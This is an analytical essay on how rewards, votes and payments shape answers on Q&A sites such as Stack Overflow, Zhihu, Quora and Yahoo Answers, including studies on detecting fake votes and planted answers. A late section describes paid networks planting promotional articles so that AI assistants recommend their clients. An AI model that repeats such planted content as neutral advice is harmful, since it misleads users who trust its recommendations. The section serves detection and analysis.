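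If the model is right, what a badge rewards matters more than the badge itself. Stack Overflow awards badges for the number of edits a user makes to answers, regardless of how much each edit improves them. *How Do Users Revise Answers on Technical Q&A Websites?* (Wang, Chen and Hassan, 2018) found that other users were more likely to undo revisions made on days when the reviser had made more than usual, and that those revisions tended to be small changes to the text. Some people stopped revising once they had their first revision badge. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of the easily measured task, because an edit that corrects a comma counts as much as one that replaces a broken line of code. An AI tool can now produce hundreds of comma corrections in minutes.

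Badges can also change how others treat the person who holds one. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Nakasai and colleagues, which found that open-source developers responded faster to bug reports from people with a badge for donating. Donors therefore have a reason to want the badge besides collecting it.

### What a reputation score adds up

Many people treat a Stack Overflow score as evidence of skill, and some employers look at it when hiring. Wang, German and colleagues, in *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, broke down the points of 93,053 users who each had at least 1,000 in March 2017. A typical user's most successful answer earned 12% of their points, and their top five earned 29%. For the median user, 35% of answers earned no points. One accepted answer with 27,928 upvotes was worth at least 279,280 points, more than all but 105 users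 had earned in total.

Of these users, 13.8% earned most of their points by asking questions. That share has probably grown since 2019, when Stack Overflow retroactively doubled the points for question upvotes. Anyone who had earned more than a third of their points from questions before the change would have earned more than half from questions after it.

Wang and colleagues propose a "v-index", modelled on the h-index for scientists. A user has a v-index of 20 after writing 20 answers with at least 20 upvotes each, so one very popular answer hardly raises it. Someone who posts a chatbot's replies in large numbers could still score well if enough of them attract upvotes.

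### Votes that follow earlier votes

Stack Exchange shows each answer's vote total and its writer's reputation and badges, and lists the answers with the highest totals first. Voters may use these as shortcuts instead of judging the answer. Dev cites research in which Reddit users voted on 73% of posts without first viewing the content.

Measuring the effect is difficult because a good answer would attract both early and late votes even if nobody could see the totals. Dev addressed this with instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that changes the early votes but has no other connection to the later ones. Dev studied 1.9 million answers on the English, mathematics and Super User sites, and split each question's votes into early and late at the point when its answers had received a set share of all their votes, between 5% and 30%. How soon an answer arrived, and in what order,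 affects how many votes it has by that point, whatever its quality. Dev used this variation to estimate how early votes and position influence later votes.

For reputation, Dev used the popularity of the questions the writer had answered before. Two equally able people can have very different scores because one happened to answer questions that more people read.

Compared with this method, an ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understated the influence of position by a factor of up to 1.9 and that of gold badges, the rarest kind, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. On the English site, the method's estimates imply that doubling a writer's gold badges raises an answer's score by very roughly 30%, and doubling the writer's reputation score raises it by about 6%.

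These estimates depend on assumptions that the data can't fully test. An answer that arrives early may also be accepted early, and the acceptance mark could itself attract votes. If so, arrival time affects later votes in a way the method doesn't account for. The estimates for gold badges and reputation scores come from separate models that use the same information about past questions, so the gold badge estimate may include the effect of the rest of the writer's profile.

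Dev suggests that sites could hide these signals until a person has voted, or delay voting. Position is the easiest signal for an operator to change. Showing answers in random order for the first few days would spread readers' attention more evenly. Sites cannot redo the votes already in their archives. If a company used those votes as quality labels for an AI model, the model would learn from the effects of reputation and position as well as quality.

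### Growth and unanswered questions

More users bring more questions as well as more answers. Dev compared the monthly activity of 156 Stack Exchange sites and found that most of them, particularly those with over 500 active users a month, had fewer answers per question as they grew. On Super User, a site about personal computers, a 1% increase in users came with a 0.95% drop in answers per question, and the share of questions with any answer also fell. Only five sites showed a strong opposite trend, including the one for theoretical computer science, where a 1% increase in users came with 0.8% more answers per question.

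In Dev's model of the site about academic life, the number of answers is proportional to questions^0.18 × answerers^0.65. If the numbers of questions and answerers both double, the number of answers rises by about 78%, so each question gets about 11% fewer. Newcomers contribute less than earlier users, and the typical new user asks more than they answer. Most answers come from a stable group who stay for many months.

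Size and age are hard to separate in these data because a site usually grows as it gets older. By then the common questions already have answers, so new ones may be more obscure. On Stack Overflow, the share of questions that were deleted or unanswered rose from 22% in 2011 to 39% in 2014, according to figures Dev cites from a study by Srba and colleagues. Any estimate of ChatGPT's effect on the site has to allow for this decline, which started years earlier.

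All of these sites award points for answers at the same rate, whether there are too many answers or too few. Dev recommends adjusting incentives to a site's size, for example by choosing whether to focus on keeping existing users or attracting new ones. For a site like Super User, the activity record supports keeping existing users.

### Old answers at the top

Votes don't expire, so an answer that was correct ten years ago can stay above one that is correct today. Suppose an old answer has 300 votes and still gains two a month because people see it first. A better answer arrives lower on the page and gains five a month. It needs 100 months, more than eight years, to catch up. The new answer would gain votes faster at the top, but it can't move there until it has more votes than the old one.

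Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, found that many obsolete answers were probably already obsolete when posted, and that few were ever updated. Updating an answer earns few points. An accepted edit to someone else's answer earns 2, while a new answer to a new question earns 10 for each upvote. An AI model trained on this archive with votes as the measure of quality will tend to prefer outdated methods, and a reader who copies the top answer may do the same.

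To keep its old pages useful, Naver has allowed unlimited follow-up questions and responses since April 2024. It expects answers to become deeper and more trustworthy as these accumulate, but that depends on people returning to old pages, which earns them no particular reward.

Bounties can reward people for answering old questions. Zhou and colleagues describe a question from November 2009 that had five answers when a user posted a bounty on it in January 2015. It then received twelve more. But only 4% of the bounties in their data went to questions more than a year old.

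## What happened when platforms started or stopped paying

Most comparisons drawn from site records are between people who chose their own prices, subjects and sites. When an operator starts paying on a certain date, researchers can compare the same people before and after. Economists call this a natural experiment because the researchers did not make the change. It is weaker evidence than random assignment but stronger than a comparison at a single point in time, because the date does not depend on how hard a question was or who felt like answering it.

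A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the whole site was changing. In May 2016, Zhihu launched Zhihu Live, which let members charge admission to live talks, while answers to questions stayed unpaid. According to a 2022 summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), the monthly contributions of members who gave talks fell by 18.3% over the next two years, while those of members who gave no talks fell by 32.8%. The speakers' decline alone would look like crowding out. But for every 100 contributions each group had made before, speakers now made about 82 and the others about 67, so speakers contributed about 22% more than they would have if they had followed the other members' trend.

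This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if nothing had changed. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand and choose comparison users whose histories resemble those of the people affected.

### Paid talks and free answers at Zhihu

The Zhihu figures come from Wang, Li and Hui's *Monetary Incentives and Knowledge Spillover* (2022), which followed 2,240 speakers and 4,467 other members. The researchers matched speakers with members who had been on the site for a similar time and had written answers similar in number, length and upvotes. According to their online appendix, the matched speakers wrote 10.7% more free answers a month in the two years after the launch, about half the increase in the raw totals.

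They also divided the speakers into four groups by the half-year in which they gave their first talk. The short-run increase ranged from 9.4% to 40.8% and was larger for those who started later. Speakers seem to have begun answering more questions two or three months before their first talk, presumably to build an audience for it.

Cong, Zhao and Zhang (2025) studied the same launch in *Understanding Users' Content Contribution Behavior When Knowledge Can Be Priced* and also found that members who joined the programme began to answer more, while the others' answering continued to decline. Their web appendices (2024) cover 50,961 users. Those who joined had 8,374 followers on average, against 1,316 for the rest. When the researchers compared about 1,150 of those who joined with the same number of similar members, joining was associated with 50% more free answers. Across all users, the estimate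 was 88% with one statistical model and 19% with another, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size.

The launch's timing was close to random from a member's point of view. Nobody searched for "Zhihu Live" on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, before the middle of May 2016, and the first speaker received her invitation on 14 May and spoke two days later. Cong and colleagues also tested five false launch dates in October and November 2015 and found no effect for any of them.

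But members chose whether to give talks, and someone who hoped to make a living from public speaking might have started answering more in 2016 anyway. Cong and colleagues calculated that a hidden trait could explain their result if it raised one matched member's odds of joining to about 1.8 times the other's. They find this reassuring, but ambition could easily make that much difference, and it is hard to judge from a profile page.

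Kuang, Huang and colleagues (2019) also studied the launch, and found that financial incentives led members to share more knowledge for free and to socialise more on the site, but not to seek more knowledge. The three teams broadly agree, so their findings are unlikely to be due to chance. But all three studied the same launch on the same site, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

### Free answers as advertising

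Payment may have increased free contributions on Zhihu because they helped sell the paid talks. Zhihu told members about an upcoming talk if they had, for example, upvoted the speaker's answers, so each popular answer added potential customers. Cong and colleagues found that speakers timed their answers around their talks and chose related topics. The increase in free contributions was larger for less established speakers and for those with more competition, who had more to gain from being noticed.

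Speakers also wrote more articles, but Wang and colleagues found that 16% of their articles mentioned or linked to the talks. Most of the increase disappeared when those articles were excluded. The extra answers are harder to explain as advertising, since other members chose the questions.

Wang and colleagues then compared speakers who charged more than Zhihu's default admission fee with those who charged the default or less. The percentages below are the increases in free answers relative to similar members who gave no talks.

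| First talk | Lower fee | Higher fee |
|---|---|---|
| First half-year after the launch | −5% (not significant) | 12% |
| Second half-year | 6% (not significant) | 25% |
| Third half-year | 15% | 38% |
| Fourth half-year | 39% | 41% |

The researchers conclude that money was a major reason for the extra answers. The first three rows fit this conclusion. However, speakers set their own fees, and those who expected to draw a full audience at a high fee may have been more committed to the site in other ways. In the last group, the fee made almost no difference.

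This kind of spillover depends on readers seeing who wrote an answer. If an answer engine condenses several people's replies into one paragraph and the reader never opens the originals, a free answer brings its author few customers. Similarly, if an AI company pays experts to write or check answers privately, their free work on a public site would help them get more of that paid work only if the company recruited there.

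### Did the free answers get worse?

To check whether quality fell as people wrote more answers, Wang and colleagues hired workers on a Chinese crowdsourcing site to rate 39,328 answers from 1 to 5, without showing them the writer's name or the number of upvotes. Ratings of the speakers' answers rose by 0.03 of a point relative to the comparison group, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.08. This null result is much more informative than the one from Google Answers, which was based on 75 answers and could not rule out a large change in either direction.

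The ratings correlated strongly with answer length (0.62 on a logarithmic scale) and weakly with upvotes (0.38). Wang and colleagues take the first correlation to mean that length is a good indicator of quality. It could also mean that untrained raters like long answers, as Chen and colleagues suspected of the students who rated answers for Harper's experiment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the link with upvotes is weak because writers with many followers collect more upvotes.

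Cong's earlier master's thesis, *Understanding users' content contribution behavior when content can be priced* (2018), reached a different conclusion about quality. It found that members who could charge for content wrote more free content, but of lower quality. The raters hired by Wang and colleagues judged only one of the four groups, from six months before its starting date to six months after, so the two findings may be about different people.

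### When payment reduced free work

The gains at Zhihu shrank over time and reversed for some speakers. Wang and colleagues looked separately at speakers who soon stopped giving talks. Among those who had started in the first half-year, free answers were about 3% above the comparison group's at first, then fell to 5%, 12% and, in the fourth half-year, 19% below. Among those who started in the second half-year, free answers fell from 9% above to 16% below within eighteen months.

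Crowding out would produce this pattern after payment ends. Wang and colleagues also tested whether speakers had cut back because they left Zhihu or because they were disappointed with the money. Only 3% to 5% had left, depending on the group, and excluding them from the analysis changed the results little. Disappointment does not fit well either, because speakers who had earned a lot for their level of reputation cut back at least as much as those who had earned little.

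People who stop giving talks may instead be losing interest in the site. They would then answer less even if they had never been paid, and matching on their earlier activity would not detect this. Speakers who continued had also earned more from the start, with a typical first talk bringing in about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500), compared with about 6,300 yuan for those who stopped. Crowding out is a reasonable explanation for the decline, but a selection effect could account for much of it.

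Low pay is a more consistent warning sign. In 2016, Zhihu launched another paid product, Zhi Hu, alongside Zhihu Live. *The spillover effects of different monetary incentive levels* (Qi, Wang and Yan, 2021) compared high-yield and low-yield incentives among the site's health experts. The high-yield incentive raised both the number and the quality of their free contributions. The low-yield one reduced both at first, and the number stayed down in the long term. Health experts have well-paid work elsewhere, so they may be especially likely to find a small payment insulting or not worth the time. Because the two launches overlapped, some of the effects that other Zhihu studies attribute to talks may be due to Zhi Hu.

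Randomized experiments have had similar results. In *Mitigating the Adverse Effect of Monetary Incentives on Voluntary Contributions Online*, Qiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested two remedies from psychology for the loss of quality that small payments can cause: goal-setting, which gives people a target, and challenge-seeking, which encourages them to take on something difficult. When either remedy was combined with a small payment, people contributed more without a loss of quality.

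*Overcoming the Crowding-Out Effect of Monetary Incentive on Pro-Social Behavior* (2017), a conference version, reports that the least altruistic participants benefited most from the remedies. This is encouraging for a site that pays strangers, since payment tends to attract people who have little other reason to be there. But goals work by making people want to do better, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's reply can meet a target for the length or number of answers without doing any better.

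The same team used difference-in-differences to study Amazon product reviews in *Incentive Provision and Pro-Social Behaviors*, and found changes consistent with crowding out after reviewers received incentives. A study by Conti and colleagues, which Jiang cites, found that payment diverted open-source programmers' effort away from work for the community. Reviews and community work may attract fewer paying customers than Zhihu answers do, which could be why payment displaced them.

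Payment at Zhihu therefore increased free work when it was substantial and ongoing and free answers brought in an audience for the paid ones. Small payments reduced free work, and people may also have done less of it once they stopped earning. Ho and colleagues' experiment on Mechanical Turk, where an extra dollar improved proofreading, is consistent with this, because those workers had come for the money and had no voluntary effort for payment to displace.

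### Charging people to read other people's answers

A site can also change who pays. On Fenda, anyone could listen to an existing answer for about 14 cents, and several other sites have added a similar feature. In *More Can Be Less*, Gao, Mehra and Liu (2026) use game theory to study who gains when a paid site adds this feature. The feature attracts people who would never have paid for a personal answer. It also tempts some people who would have asked their own question to settle for a cheaper answer to someone else's, which is called cannibalization.

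Fenda could lose revenue when people listened to answers instead of asking questions. The company kept about 1.4 cents from each 14-cent listen and about 25 cents from a $2.49 question, so it would need about 17 new listeners to make up for each asker who switched to listening.

Gao and colleagues find that the site can gain or lose from the feature. Answerers can raise their fees even though the feature competes with them, and in the 2022 version of the paper some users end up worse off. These results come from a model, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens.

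Using records from a Chinese paid question-and-answer site, Liu, Jin and Tong (2026), in *Pay to view or pay to ask?*, found that demand for an expert's paid answers first rose and then fell as the expert's stock of shared answers grew. A few shared answers may attract customers by serving as samples, while a large stock may leave them little to ask. Another possible explanation is that experts with many shared answers had joined earlier and were past their peak. A chatbot offers a much larger stock of cheap answers, and neither the expert nor the site earns anything when someone uses it instead.

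### Mahalo's sponsored questions

Companies have also started and stopped payments without any researcher setting up a comparison group, as with Mahalo's 25-cent rewards for free questions. Askers did not choose these rewards, so comparing such questions before and after February 2009 could have shown how 25 cents affected the answers. Hsieh and colleagues used the change only as a cut-off date for part of their sample.

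Mahalo Answers later closed, but this is poor evidence against sponsoring questions. Mahalo relied heavily on visitors from Google and lost much of its traffic when Google changed its ranking in February 2011 to demote low-quality pages.

### Quora pays for questions, then for answers

Quora introduced its Partner Program in 2018. TechCrunch's *Quora is shutting down the English version of its Partner Program* (2022) reports that Quora invited selected users to write questions and paid them based on the traffic those questions drew. The programme paid nothing to the people who answered. Some of the site's most prominent writers had suggested sharing revenue after Quora began to show advertisements in 2016, according to a Slate article by Nitish Pahwa quoted in the mjtsai blog post *Why Quora Isn't Useful Anymore* (2024). One of them, named Williams, joined the programme and told Slate that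 it was about thinking up questions that would attract more views, and did not encourage good answers.

Quora's choice to pay for questions was unusual. Dev found that most Stack Exchange sites had fewer answers per question as they grew, so a typical site is short of answers. Writing a question takes seconds, and a partner had no reason to care whether anyone could answer it. But each question also helped Quora's business by creating a page that could appear in Google's results and carry advertisements.

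Quora closed the English programme to new questions on 1 September 2022 and stopped paying for old ones at the end of that month. William Gunn, its head of communications, said the programme had done its job of getting good answers to questions that people were searching for but nobody had yet asked. Quora credited partners with tens of millions of questions. That figure counts the questions the company paid for, including any that people would have asked anyway. Some partners had complained for years that they earned very little even when their posts drew many readers.

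The programme continued in German, Japanese, Spanish and more than a dozen other languages, which Quora described as newer editions that still needed help to grow. These languages could have served as a comparison group for English, but ChatGPT appeared less than three months later and may not have affected every language equally. Any change in English activity after that could be due to ChatGPT or to the end of the programme in English.

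Other things also changed while the programme ran. A former employee told Slate that Quora had shortened questions, officially to make them more visible on Google, which made it harder to ask the detailed questions that specialists could answer. According to Slashdot's *Is AI Hastening the Demise of Quora?*, competition with Google and Facebook for advertising revenue forced the company to cut its support and moderation teams. In August 2019 the trade site Search Engine Roundtable ran the headline "Is Quora In Google Trouble?". Complaints about the site's quality, and later about AI-written content, therefore have several possible causes besides the payments.

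In 2021 Quora started Quora+, a different scheme that paid for answers. Subscribers pay $5 a month or $50 a year to read material that writers put behind a paywall, and Quora divides each subscription among writers according to what the subscriber reads, with extra weight for the writers they follow. Writers need a balance of at least $10 to receive a payment, according to Indie Hackers (2021), so someone with a handful of readers may wait months. Writers can also run their own subscriptions and set the price, and Quora takes 5%. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive, told The Information (2021) that within hours of the launch more writers had asked to join than the company had aimed for. This shows that writers wanted to be paid, but not whether readers wanted to subscribe.

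On Quora+, as on Zhihu Live, a writer's free answers can attract a paying audience. But a Quora+ writer, unlike a Zhihu Live speaker, can put the next answer behind the paywall, so paid work could directly replace free work. No comparison like those done at Zhihu has settled which effect was larger.

The claim that Quora ended its last payments to writers in November 2024 comes from a weak source, Ultimate WB's blog post *What Happened to Quora?*. Ultimate WB sells website-building software and uses Quora's troubles to promote it. The post still includes complaints about spammers from the partner programme, which seem inconsistent with its claim that all payments had stopped. The investment research firm Contrary Research put Quora's audience at more than 400 million monthly users in 2025. That figure counts visitors, and most visitors to a question-and-answer site have never written an answer.

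## Detection studies of fake votes and planted answers

People can fake the activity that a site rewards. Friends can upvote one another's answers, and some pairs of users on Fenda seem to have staged questions to look popular. A company can hire one person to ask about its product and another to recommend it.

Counts of detected fakes miss every fraud that nobody noticed and include honest people whose behaviour looked strange. Suppose a site has 1,000 cheats, and its software accuses 300 of them along with 200 honest users. The site would report 500 cases, and an outsider could not tell that there were really 1,000 cheats or that 200 of the accused were innocent. The software's precision, the share of its accusations that are correct, is 60%. Its recall, the share of cheats it finds, is 30%. Precision depends heavily on how common cheating is, so software that does well on a test sample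 full of cheats may do badly on a real site where they are rarer.

### Voting rings and sockpuppets on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow began cancelling suspicious votes in December 2008, the year it opened, with a script that ran every day. According to its March 2009 blog post *More Voting Anomalies*, an improved script could also recognise sockpuppets, extra accounts secretly run by someone who already has one. The script deleted sockpuppets used for voting and cancelled their votes, along with any other votes too far outside the normal pattern.

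The company kept its tests secret because it did not want users "optimizing around the various checks". Anyone who knew the threshold for suspicion could avoid detection by staying just below it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the script is wrong.

The company also promised not to ban or penalise anyone, so even if the script caught 80% of fake votes, a cheat would still gain from the other 20% and had little to lose. Moderators later became stricter. In a 2016 post that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote, one moderator explained that he had deleted the account of a user in a voting ring, a group of accounts that upvote one another to gain reputation. Ring members who had contributed more to the site got a warning instead.

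The main outside study of such fraud is *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers read 1,697 posts from the boards where users discuss how the Stack Exchange sites are run, and found four types of reputation fraud, including voting rings. In their 2021 preprint they had listed six types, among them revenge downvoting and the misuse of bounties and edits, and had called voting rings the most prevalent because users mentioned them most. But they had found the posts by searching for "voting ring", and only 74 of the posts described fraud. The posts therefore show which kinds of fraud users have noticed, but they don't measure how common each kind is.

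Stack Overflow's public data do not show who cast which vote, so the researchers looked for other signs of voting rings. One algorithm links people who have answered each other's questions, 21,072 users in all, and divides them into clusters with many links within them and few between them. It then flags isolated clusters whose members behave oddly, for instance by always answering one another within a day. The other algorithm flags people whose reputation rose far more than average between two quarterly copies of the site's data.

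To test the algorithms, the researchers checked whether Stack Overflow had cancelled votes that flagged users had received. In the final version of the paper, around 60% to 80% of flagged users had lost reputation this way. The preprint gives figures for each rule and for two simpler rules used for comparison.

| Rule for selecting users | Users checked | Share with cancelled votes |
|---|---|---|
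| Gained more reputation than average | 100 | 7% |
| Lost more reputation than average | 100 | 30% |
| Isolated group, near-identical questions | 81 | 41% |
| Isolated group, 10 or more answers, all accepted | 64 | 69% |
| Isolated group, 8 or more answers, all within a day | 111 | 73% |
| Gained more than about 450 points in a quarter | 84 | 61% |
| Gained more than about 1,000 points in a quarter | 87 | 86% |
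| Gained more than about 2,000 points in a quarter | 91 | 87% |

The bottom rows are weaker evidence than the rows about groups, though they look the most impressive. Stack Overflow cancels votes whenever it deletes the voter's account, even if the voter asked it to. It also cancels a burst of downvotes by one angry user, so the victim would count as a confirmed fraud. Users who have received more votes are more likely to have had at least one voter leave. Confirmed users from the sudden-gain algorithm had an average reputation of 19,190, which takes roughly 1,500 upvotes. If only one voter in 500 later closed their account, 95% of such users would have a cancelled vote even if none of them had cheated.

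Sudden gains can also be legitimate, for example when a single answer becomes very popular. The confirmed users lost only 147 points on average, less than 1% of their reputation. The comparison with the simpler rules is unfair, because the researchers appear to have checked three months of history for those rules but the full history for the algorithms.

Confirmed members of isolated groups had a much lower average reputation (5,501) and lost more points (about 260). In 54% of the groups that answered within a day, every member had lost points, which is unlikely to result from strangers leaving the site. Some groups may still be innocent, such as two colleagues who help each other at work.

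The test can also make the algorithms look worse than they are, because it counts a correct accusation as a false alarm if Stack Overflow missed the ring. Banned users disappear from the data completely, so the worst offenders may be missing.

Like the researchers, anyone who trains an AI model on the public archive with votes as quality labels cannot see who cast the votes. They have to rely on Stack Overflow's secret script to have removed the fake ones.

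### Abuse reports on Yahoo Answers

Yahoo Answers relied on its users to report posts that broke the rules, and human inspectors checked the reports before deleting anything. Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues studied 10 million of these reports from 2012 and 2013 in *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015). The site had 1.5 million active users at the time, and Yahoo suspended about 9% of them. The rules also covered insults and harassment, so the 9% figure is not a rate of fake answers.

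The reports were mostly accurate, although Yahoo gave no points for correct ones and no penalty for false ones. People who reported more answers also had more reports upheld (a correlation of 0.92). Yahoo deleted 97% of the offending posts on the day they appeared. But *Privacy Concerns vs. User Behavior in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that just under 8% of users made 90% of the reports on the site, so most of the reporting would stop if they left.

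Reports were a much worse guide to which accounts Yahoo should suspend. About 32% of users had received at least one, and Yahoo suspended only 16% of those. Busy users collect reports because they post a lot. Yahoo had suspended 54% of the answerers in the top 1% by number of reports. That share rose to 65% when the researchers ranked answerers by reports beyond the number expected for their activity.

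About 40% of suspended users had never been reported. They posted less and had fewer followers than other users. Three quarters of reports came from people within five steps of the accused in the site's network of followers, compared with 9% under random assignment. Regular users can therefore miss an account that nobody follows, even if its answers still reach visitors from search engines.

Kayes and colleagues then trained a program, called a classifier, to tell suspended users from the rest. They report 83% accuracy and 97% precision. But a program that suspended nobody would have been 91% accurate, because 91% of users were not suspended. The 97% precision is for identifying users who were not suspended. The classifier caught 73% of suspended users and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag about 6,600 and wrongly flag about 15,000, so roughly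 seven in ten flagged users would not have been suspended by Yahoo. Such a program could help inspectors decide where to look, but it should not suspend anyone by itself.

### Paid posters on Chinese sites

In China, people who post for pay while posing as ordinary users are known as the "Internet water army". *Battling the Internet Water Army* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2011) describes the trade from the inside, because one of the researchers registered as a paid poster. A campaign had a manager and separate teams for training, posting, supplying accounts and keeping webmasters friendly. Posters, often students or unemployed people, earned 30 or 50 cents for each post that passed a check, and nothing if the site deleted it. A site that deletes planted posts quickly therefore hurts the business, though less now that a chatbot can write a replacement in seconds.

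The researchers trained a classifier on comments from one news site and tested it on another, where they had read users' comments and judged 82 users to be paid posters. The classifier found 60 of the 82 and wrongly flagged 3 of the 141 other users. Repetition was an important clue. On the first site, 79% of paid posters had posted at least six pairs of very similar comments, compared with 4% of other users. Without this clue, the classifier found only 32 paid posters and wrongly flagged 33 other users. Chatbots can easily reword comments, so repetition is probably a much weaker clue today.

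Paid posters on a question-and-answer site can control the question as well as the answer. Ding, Gong and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Spammers in Community Question Answering*, describe spammers who pose as askers and pick their partners' answers as best, so the best-answer mark shows only which answer the campaign wants readers to believe.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2012), in *The Best Answers?*, looked for planted answers on Baidu Zhidao, a Chinese site similar to Yahoo Answers. They examined 4,998 questions, each paired with its best answer, and judged 2,147 of the pairs to be planted. The share was high because they had started from products with known promotional campaigns. The usual signs of quality did not separate planted answers from real ones. Planted answers were often long and relevant, and some gave sensible advice before mentioning the product. They received about as many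 likes and competing answers as real ones. The wording was a better clue, as was whether the asker and answerer had taken part in earlier campaigns.

The researchers then simulated live use by testing their classifier on 200 questions at a time and retraining it after each round. In the last few rounds, its precision and recall were both above 80%. The table for one poor round lists 92% of planted answers as caught and 71% as missed, which cannot both be right. The table's four figures add up to 200, so they are almost certainly counts, meaning that the classifier caught 92 of 163 planted answers. Without retraining, it missed most planted answers in every round. A site that uses such a tool must keep paying people to label new examples.

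An account's record is useful only while the poster keeps the account. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Collusive Spamming Activities in Community Question Answering*, traced 2,625 paid campaigns through the job sites that advertised them and found about 40,000 planted questions. The average worker had created about 90 accounts, and one had up to 11,000. Apart from the answers marked as best, the questions drew about 24,000 replies, and only 12.5% of these appeared to come from ordinary users, so a reader who compared several answers would mostly have been comparing advertisements. Since workers can replace blocked accounts, the researchers looked for groups of similar posts that appeared close together in time.

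They also checked a random sample of 896 answers to other questions from the same period and judged five of them (0.6%) to be planted. The sample left out questions already known to be fake, so the true share was higher. When planted answers are this rare, even a good detector will flag mostly genuine answers. If the 2011 classifier worked as well on these answers as it had on news comments, it would correctly flag about 400 of every 100,000 answers and wrongly flag about 2,100.

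### Promotional posts aimed at AI answer engines

A planted answer on a question site usually had to tell readers how to reach the seller. *Detecting Promotion Campaigns in Community Question Answering* (Li et al., 2015) traced spam through the contact channels it contained. Its method outperformed several methods that judged answer quality, in a test on more than 6 million entries from a Chinese site. A company doesn't need to plant contact details for an answer engine. It needs only its name in the pages the engine reads, because a customer who hears the name can search for it.

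Businesses now sell this as part of "generative engine optimization", which means shaping web content so that AI services mention or cite it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, finds strong evidence that a page can change an answer once the engine has retrieved it. An engine's output also varies with the date, the user's location and the wording of the question. Pages that anyone can write are a common source. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a study by Mochizuki and colleagues in which such pages supplied about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions, though most of those pages may be honest.

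In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one commercial operation on three Chinese platforms for articles and videos. They ordered two articles about a made-up company, then used the accounts that published them to find others promoting the same clients. They found 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles that they classified as paid promotion. The accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts, but those on Bilibili, the video site at the centre of the study, had a median of nine followers.

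These totals contain errors in both directions. The researchers estimate they found about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts their method could reach. Only 11% of the articles named an identified client in the title, and the researchers classified the rest by their format, wording and the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels, but agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). The number of accounts is therefore more reliable than the number of articles.

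The researchers then put shoppers' questions to nine AI assistants in October 2026, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and checked where the cited pages came from.

| Rule for attributing a cited page to the network | Share of cited pages | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| A known network account wrote it | 4.5% | Too low, since it misses copies on other sites |
| It also counts if it resembles a network article or names the client | 20% | Too high, since it includes genuine coverage |

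All nine questions behind these shares concerned products that the network was promoting, so the figures are not estimates for AI answers in general.

In a second test, the researchers asked eight of the assistants about the product categories of 14 clients with long campaigns. The answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. The clients' rate is high for little-known brands, but it does not show how much the campaigns contributed. Comparing the clients with equally small brands that had bought no articles, or with the same clients before their campaigns, would better show the effect. The questions also imitated the titles of the promotional articles, which made the assistants more likely to find them.

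Two other cases are better evidence that planted articles change answers. In March 2026, a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast showed a company getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind within days. Because the product was invented, it had no reputation that could explain the result. In the second case, Tang and colleagues asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, to rank makers of road bikes. Two of its three answers described "one king and four queens", with a client of the network as king. The network had published 1,185 articles naming that client since June 2024, and more than half of the pages behind Wenxin's answers had the client's brand or the phrase in their titles.

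Evidence about discussion forums is weaker. *The Discovery Gap* (2026) tested whether new products with more mentions on Reddit were more visible in AI models' recommendations, and at first found no link (a correlation of 0.05). The correlation rose to 0.40 after the author removed 52 products with generic names, 46% of the sample, because searches for names like "Cursor" had picked up unrelated posts. The reason is sensible, but the author made this decision after the first result. Good products also get more mentions without anyone planting them.

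Planted articles look like ordinary ones, so reading each article separately is a poor way to detect them. Tang and colleagues instead found their network through signs of coordination, such as several accounts writing about the same obscure brand on the same day. A rule based on such signs had precision and recall of about 92%. Companies that run both an assistant and a publishing platform are well placed to use this kind of evidence. Baidu, for example, owns both Wenxin and one of the three platforms in the study. Chinese regulators have launched a campaign against such malicious marketing, and the country's advertising law requires advertisements to be recognisable as such.

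A network can replace a blocked account cheaply, but its posts still have to name the paying client. Assistants could therefore give less weight to pages that name a brand with a known campaign. This would expose honest companies to a version of Stack Overflow's revenge voting, because a rival could pay for articles praising them to get them demoted.

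## Case reports of AI-written answers submitted for rewards

The Chinese campaigns that planted answers needed a staff. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, one person could do the writing, and sites still rewarded answers. Most of what is known about AI-written answers submitted for rewards comes from the people who had to deal with them. Their accounts have no comparison groups, but some include counts. The best counts come from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, because maintainers have to decide whether each report is correct.

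### Stack Overflow's ban

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the volunteers who happened to be on the site that weekend made the decision, and they called the ban temporary because they felt they had no right to impose a permanent one. They objected that too many of the answers were wrong but looked as if they might be good. Users who could not or would not check the answers had posted thousands of them. Showing that an answer was bad often took a close reading by an expert, and there were too few volunteers to do this.

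The points system did little to discourage these users. An upvote added five times as many points as a downvote removed, so someone who pasted in chatbot replies broke even if one in six votes was an upvote.

The moderators decided to sanction anyone they believe used a chatbot, even if the post would otherwise be acceptable. The ban also covers asking an AI to reword one's own answer, and it applies to everything on the site except the text of user profiles. Moderators therefore no longer have to know whether an answer is right, but they have to decide who wrote it, which is hard to tell from the text. Moderators went on strike over enforcement in 2023.

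The company has since let each site in the Stack Exchange network choose its own rule. Sites that allow AI-written text must require posters to credit the source, as they would for anyone else's work. Stack Overflow's ban was still in force on 29 July 2026 and was no longer described as temporary.

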